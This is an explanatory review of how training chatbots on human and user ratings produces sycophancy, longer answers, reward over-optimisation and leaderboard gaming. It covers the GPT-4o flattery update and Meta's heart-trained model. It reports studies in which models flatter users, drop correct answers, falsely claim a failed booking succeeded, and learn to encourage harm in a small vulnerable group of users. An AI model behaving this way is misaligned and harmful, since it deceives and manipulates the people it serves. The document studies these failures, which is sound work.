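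Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants gave such answers. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

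To find out whether human judgments were partly responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

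A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

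Part of that 95% may reflect a reasonable preference for explanations over bare statements. The crowd workers also didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so responses that agreed with those beliefs didn't flatter them. Their errors show only that they couldn't always recognise the truth. Users rating their own conversations might be more susceptible to flattery.

Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the reward model, but they were already present when it began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy declined.

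Cercas Curry and Rieser, of the Alana team, had warned in 2018 that systems trained on customer satisfaction might learn to agree with the user. They predicted the problem, but none of the contest experiments described earlier measured whether agreeing with users about facts earned higher star ratings.

Sycophancy remains common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but all the models with further training dropped answers under objection. When the objection suggested a different answer, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. Their further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters'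 comparisons may not be the only cause.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found in *Gotta Catch them all* that three forms of sycophancy produced similar text but different activity inside the model. A fix for one form may therefore leave the others intact. Progress is also hard to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found that researchers weren't checking whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. The contests, by contrast, collected plenty of user reactions but didn't measure undue agreement.

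One remedy is to change the text that the reward model scores. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, which led the reward model to select less sycophantic answers. They then used the unmodified reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Although better answers were often available, about 75% of its choices for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

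Developers have also begun to penalise sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites an account that covers both a training reward aimed at sycophancy and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025. MILABOT's team had made a cruder correction when it lowered the scores of generic replies by hand. Developers can make either correction only after they notice the bias.

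### Longer answers

Alana's team trained a ranker to favour replies from long conversations. RLHF can produce a preference for longer replies without anyone choosing it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the improvement came from longer replies. Only one set, WebGPT, came from human raters hired for the purpose.

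| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | Generated automatically |
| Longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
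| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the WebGPT data, the reward model's scores rose almost entirely because the answers got longer.

For the last row, the researchers discarded the reward model and rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

A reward based only on an answer's length, with 1 for the target length and 0.5 for half of it, produced about the same win rates as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The judges in this test were language models standing in for people, and such judges may favour longer answers.

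But a bias towards length can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the models trained with the length rule wrote 118 tokens on average. When the researchers instead chose the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented padding and pushed the trained models towards more descriptive answers.

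WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model magnified this slight preference, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned poorly from most of the comparisons and relied heavily on a few easy ones, in which the longer answer had usually won.

This problem resembles the one in the contests only in its symptom. The length of a socialbot conversation depended partly on the user, whereas a language model controls the length of its own answer and can raise its score by writing more. Alana's team also chose length deliberately, while in RLHF the reward model learned to favor it from judgments of quality.

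No remedy worked on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this produced shorter answers that beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. Another method added comparisons between a relevant answer and an answer to a different question. This weakened the correlation between reward and length without making the reward models less accurate, but the resulting language models did better than standard RLHF only on Stack.

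*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined newer methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length didn't stop answers from getting worse under heavy training and may even have added to the problem. Developers therefore have to worry about other shortcuts besides length.

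### Pushing a reward model too far

MILABOT's star policy scored highest on the estimate its team trained it to maximise, but only tied with a simple heuristic among real users. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when optimisation against a reward model continues for much longer.

Asking people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

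They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates many answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training formula. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

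Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why a reward model's score can overstate quality. If the score is true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for favorable noise, so quality improves less than the score suggests. When noise and quality vary equally, about half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise alone never makes quality fall as the score rises. A fall requires another cause, such as answers so unusual that the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, but not when they run to several pages.

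MILABOT showed the symptom, but not this rise and fall. Its team tested one version of the star policy, not a series of increasingly optimised ones, and the algorithm had adjusted only one part of the network. Serban and colleagues had also chosen the policy's settings for the highest estimated rating, which, together with the bias in the estimate, is enough to explain the disappointing result. The star policy had no advantage on the paid workers' scores, which the team hadn't used as its reward. It averaged 2.61, compared with 2.63 for the annotator policy and 2.64 for the simulator policy.

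Over-optimisation isn't needed to explain why the policy trained on MILABOT's reward model did badly with users, although this case seems a closer match. The reward model was nearly useless for choosing replies from the start. Gao and colleagues found that even large reward models barely beat guessing when they learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. MILABOT's model didn't have many more examples than that, and their ratings were noisy.

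More data and larger reward models reduced over-optimisation. In Gao's experiments, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't produce better answers for a given amount of drift.

Fresh human judgments can help too. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log(k), where β is the constant for reinforcement learning. They didn't test this prediction.

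The experiment treats the gold model's judgments as correct, so it leaves out an important source of error. Real raters can prefer a confident falsehood, and a reward model that copied such raters perfectly would still reward wrong answers.

Developers can't avoid over-optimisation simply by removing the separate reward model. The 2024 study of direct methods found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described those methods well. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise and fall in quality, and that Gao and colleagues hadn't found a precise rule for how the number of comparisons affects it. Researchers can reduce the problem, but they are still working out how much human data a given amount of training needs.

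### Comparisons instead of scores

Liang and colleagues converted Gunrock's star ratings into comparisons because individual ratings were unreliable. Christiano and colleagues had already asked people for comparisons, which they found were easier for people to give than scores in some tasks. Both teams turned a difference in scores into a probability using the same formula, which statisticians had published in 1952. Christiano's team also assumed that a rater would answer at random 10% of the time.

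Gunrock and RLHF both use comparisons because people use rating scales differently, but comparisons help more in RLHF. An InstructGPT contractor ranked several answers to one prompt, so a generous contractor and a strict one could produce the same ranking. Gunrock's conversations came from different users. If one user gave four stars and another three, the first may just have been more generous, and turning the two ratings into a comparison doesn't change that.

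Comparisons also can't correct a bias that most raters share. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in 15,000 judgments, all of which were comparisons.

Raters may benefit from seeing alternatives even when they still give scores. Hosking and colleagues showed people two answers at once but asked them to score each separately. They followed a 2018 paper by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, which found that raters agreed most under this kind of arrangement.

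Some later training methods do not use comparisons. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes Direct Preference Optimization, which still trains a language model on comparisons but without first building a separate reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. Alana's team had used similar labels in 2017, but took them from the rating of the whole conversation. Labeling each answer separately avoids the errors this introduced.

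### Did the contests influence RLHF?

The contests foreshadowed some of these problems, but there is little evidence that they influenced the later work. Christiano and colleagues published before MILABOT's results existed, and traced their method to earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings. They also learned from their own experiments that a system could exploit a learned reward.

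There is one documented link between the contests and this later training. Ouyang and colleagues write that earlier RLHF research on language was "influenced by similar work using human feedback as a reward" in areas including dialogue. One of the nine papers they cite for this is a 2019 paper by Yi and colleagues on using automatic evaluators to make spoken dialogue more coherent and engaging. Yi's co-authors include Khatri, Venkatesh and Hakkani-Tür, who also wrote Amazon's reports on the contests. The acknowledgement is brief, however, and Ouyang and colleagues cite neither MILABOT's report nor Amazon's overviews.

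Researchers may have carried lessons from the competitions into later work without citing them. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, co-wrote a 2018 paper on the ethics of dialogue systems with Ke and Pineau, two of MILABOT's authors. Dušek and Rieser, whose rating method Hosking and colleagues adopted, had both worked on Alana, but their influence there was on how to collect ratings, not how to train a model.

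Abigail See is the clearest case of someone who worked on both a contest chatbot and a later system trained on human judgments. At Stanford, she studied the complaints of Chirpy Cardinal's users, and she later co-authored DeepMind's 2022 paper on Sparrow, a dialogue agent. Her contest experience may well have been useful, but her work on both projects doesn't show which ideas, if any, came from the contest.

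## Later chatbots trained on their users' own ratings

In the Alexa Prize, users rated their own conversations, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to questions that other people had asked. Once chatbots had millions of users, several companies went back to having users rate their own conversations, and used the stars, hearts and thumbs they gave to choose or train replies.

### Training for longer conversations and returning users

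Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with GPT-J, a language model far weaker than today's. GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, a smaller reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. The socialbots' response rankers also chose among candidate replies, but here one language model wrote all the candidates.

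The team tried training the reward model to predict several different targets. One was whether the user would keep talking, which is similar to the conversation length that Alana's team had used. Another was whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one. The team then followed new users for 30 days and compared them with users whose bot had no reward model.

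| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most brought the fewest people back. The margins of error in the last column are about ±4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. Conversation length also depended on things unrelated to what the bot said. Adding a one-second delay to replies made conversations 3% shorter.

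Star ratings were less useful. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2% (±2.5), while choosing replies likely to get at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking top ratings. They measured engagement but didn't test whether the longer conversations benefited users.

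### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI assistant could put a heart on a reply they liked, and did so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Meta then trained a version of Llama 3 using three reward models at once, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varying the weight on hearts.

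In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If users started from the usual rate, a 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. But the training also made the model's general tone "more positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

Under stronger optimisation, the model also began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. Chai's reward for keeping people talking would have discouraged such goodbyes. Hearts also created a safety problem because users rarely gave them to refusals, even when the bot was right to refuse. The team relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

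Meta was more cautious with the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which are closer to socialbots than an assistant is. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind them. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch did so. But the main reward came from trained annotators, because the researchers found users' reactions too noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes only to help select training examples.

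Another remedy, described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is to predict several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

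OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT remembered users, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases.

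OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. Its account is good evidence that the company considered user ratings part of the cause, but can't show how large a part they played.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

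Amazon had faced a milder form of this choice when it picked its wildcard finalists. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI gave its testers' judgment more weight. It said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good
- let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them
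- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. This is harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user who takes bad advice may not discover the result for months, if ever.

### Do people rate flattery higher?

OpenAI's users may have liked the update for reasons other than flattery, so experiments that vary only whether the chatbot takes the user's side are better evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two such experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and the version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

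In the first two experiments listed below, people imagined themselves on the side of a quarrel that Reddit users had judged wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the live experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

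The table shows how much approval changed people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Believed they were in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply was said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
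| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave approving responses higher ratings even though these responses left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also didn't seem to recognise the flattery. In the earlier experiments, participants called the chatbot objective or fair about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them.

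The question about using the chatbot again resembles Alexa's question about speaking with a socialbot again. The quality gain in the live chat, 0.46 on a seven-point scale, would be about 0.3 on a five-star scale. If ratings varied as much as Sounding Board's, a team could have detected a gain that size with about 340 ratings for each version. A team running an ordinary A/B test would therefore have had a good chance of picking the flattering bot.

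However, these experiments compared approval with outright disapproval. A tactful answer that took both people's sides might have scored as well as flattery, or better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that condemning users reduces their goodwill toward a chatbot, but not how much a balanced answer would reduce it.

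Commercial chatbots already tended to side with the user. Researchers gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Learning which users to manipulate

If users reward approval, further training on their ratings might teach a model to do worse things than flatter them. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues used other language models to simulate users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small Llama 3 model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and learned from the new ratings.

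Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about wanting to do something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
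| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having a good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. In the booking task, the user couldn't see the failure, just as when Sounding Board misheard a user and carried on.

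It was unrealistic to assume that every therapy user would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage harm in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. At first, the descriptions of the easily influenced users hinted that they were gullible, but the researchers say the model could still target them without that hint. Paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

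The researchers tried two remedies, both with disappointing results. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so developers relying on those tests would have overestimated its safety.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans. The filter was worse at detecting this subtler behaviour.

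These experiments can't show how common such behaviour would be in real products. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the feedback in the third situation unrealistic. The results do show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, and that average safety scores may not reveal this.

### Public votes on anonymous answers

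Developers can also use user ratings to decide which version of a chatbot to release, without training on them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the same formula that Liang and colleagues used for Gunrock's conversations.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators later complained about Meta too, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it should have made clear that the model it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

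A company that tests many versions can gain in two ways, the first of which is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company can exploit that noise by keeping the higher score. With margins of about ±21 points, picking the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

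The two sides disagreed about how much luck could add to a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. Arena objected that the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would disappear as new votes arrived.

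New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version voters really prefer. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators defending this as "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. It is positive if voters prefer better answers, but if they prefer flattery or a confident tone, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

Companies could also train on conversations from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judged this test, not human voters.

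Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its service. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several private versions, and Arena still shares conversation data with them. But Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, and it publishes a list of retired models.

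### How far the comparison with the contests holds

The socialbot teams optimised for user ratings much less than later chatbot developers did. Chai's researchers trained reward models on up to 24 million examples, while MILABOT's team had about five thousand rated conversations. Most other socialbot teams changed their bots by hand, so a student who wrote a flattering line would have known it was there, whereas OpenAI had to discover what its training had produced.

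The older bots also had fewer ways to flatter users. Their rankers could choose only from replies that the bots' components had generated, whereas a language model trained on ratings can change the wording of every answer.

Short conversations probably protected users less than it might seem. Participants in Cheng's study changed their view of a quarrel after eight rounds of conversation, or after reading a single reply. The topic mattered more. A socialbot that agreed with someone about Superman could do little harm, and the teams had to avoid giving medical, legal and financial advice. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, were asking it about deeply personal matters, which OpenAI said had been much less common a year earlier.

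Socialbots also had little information about the people they talked to. A user's name or answers to a personality quiz gave a bot far less information than months of saved conversations can give a later chatbot.

The contests had better data in one respect, because users rated many of their conversations with socialbots but seldom put a heart on a message from Meta's assistant. A model trained on hearts therefore learns from a small and probably unusual set of messages.

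### Agreeable manners or agreement with users' beliefs?

The contest reports describe many ways the bots were agreeable, such as praising users' choices. Gunrock's "High five! We share the same thoughts!" comes closest to sycophancy about beliefs, since the bot claimed to share the user's opinion. But that opinion was about a film, so it had no correct answer, and the bot might have given every user the same opinion.

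Researchers would need to find a bot changing its answer to suit the user to show sycophancy about beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found this when they told AI assistants that they liked or disliked an argument. Many socialbots had little opportunity to change their answers this way because their teams had prepared so much of what they said in advance. SlugBot even disagreed with users about fictional characters.

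A chatbot's manner and the beliefs it endorses can affect ratings differently, so evidence about manner can't settle the question about beliefs. In Cheng's first experiment, a warm, casual tone made no significant difference to how people rated a reply's quality or whether they would use the chatbot again, while approval of the user raised both. In Gunrock's experiment, a livelier manner raised ratings with no change in what the bot endorsed. Manner may matter more in spoken small talk, and approval more when someone wants advice about a quarrel.

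None of the contest experiments described earlier tested this directly. A team could have done so by randomly assigning users to a bot that agreed with their opinions or one that politely disputed them, then comparing the ratings.
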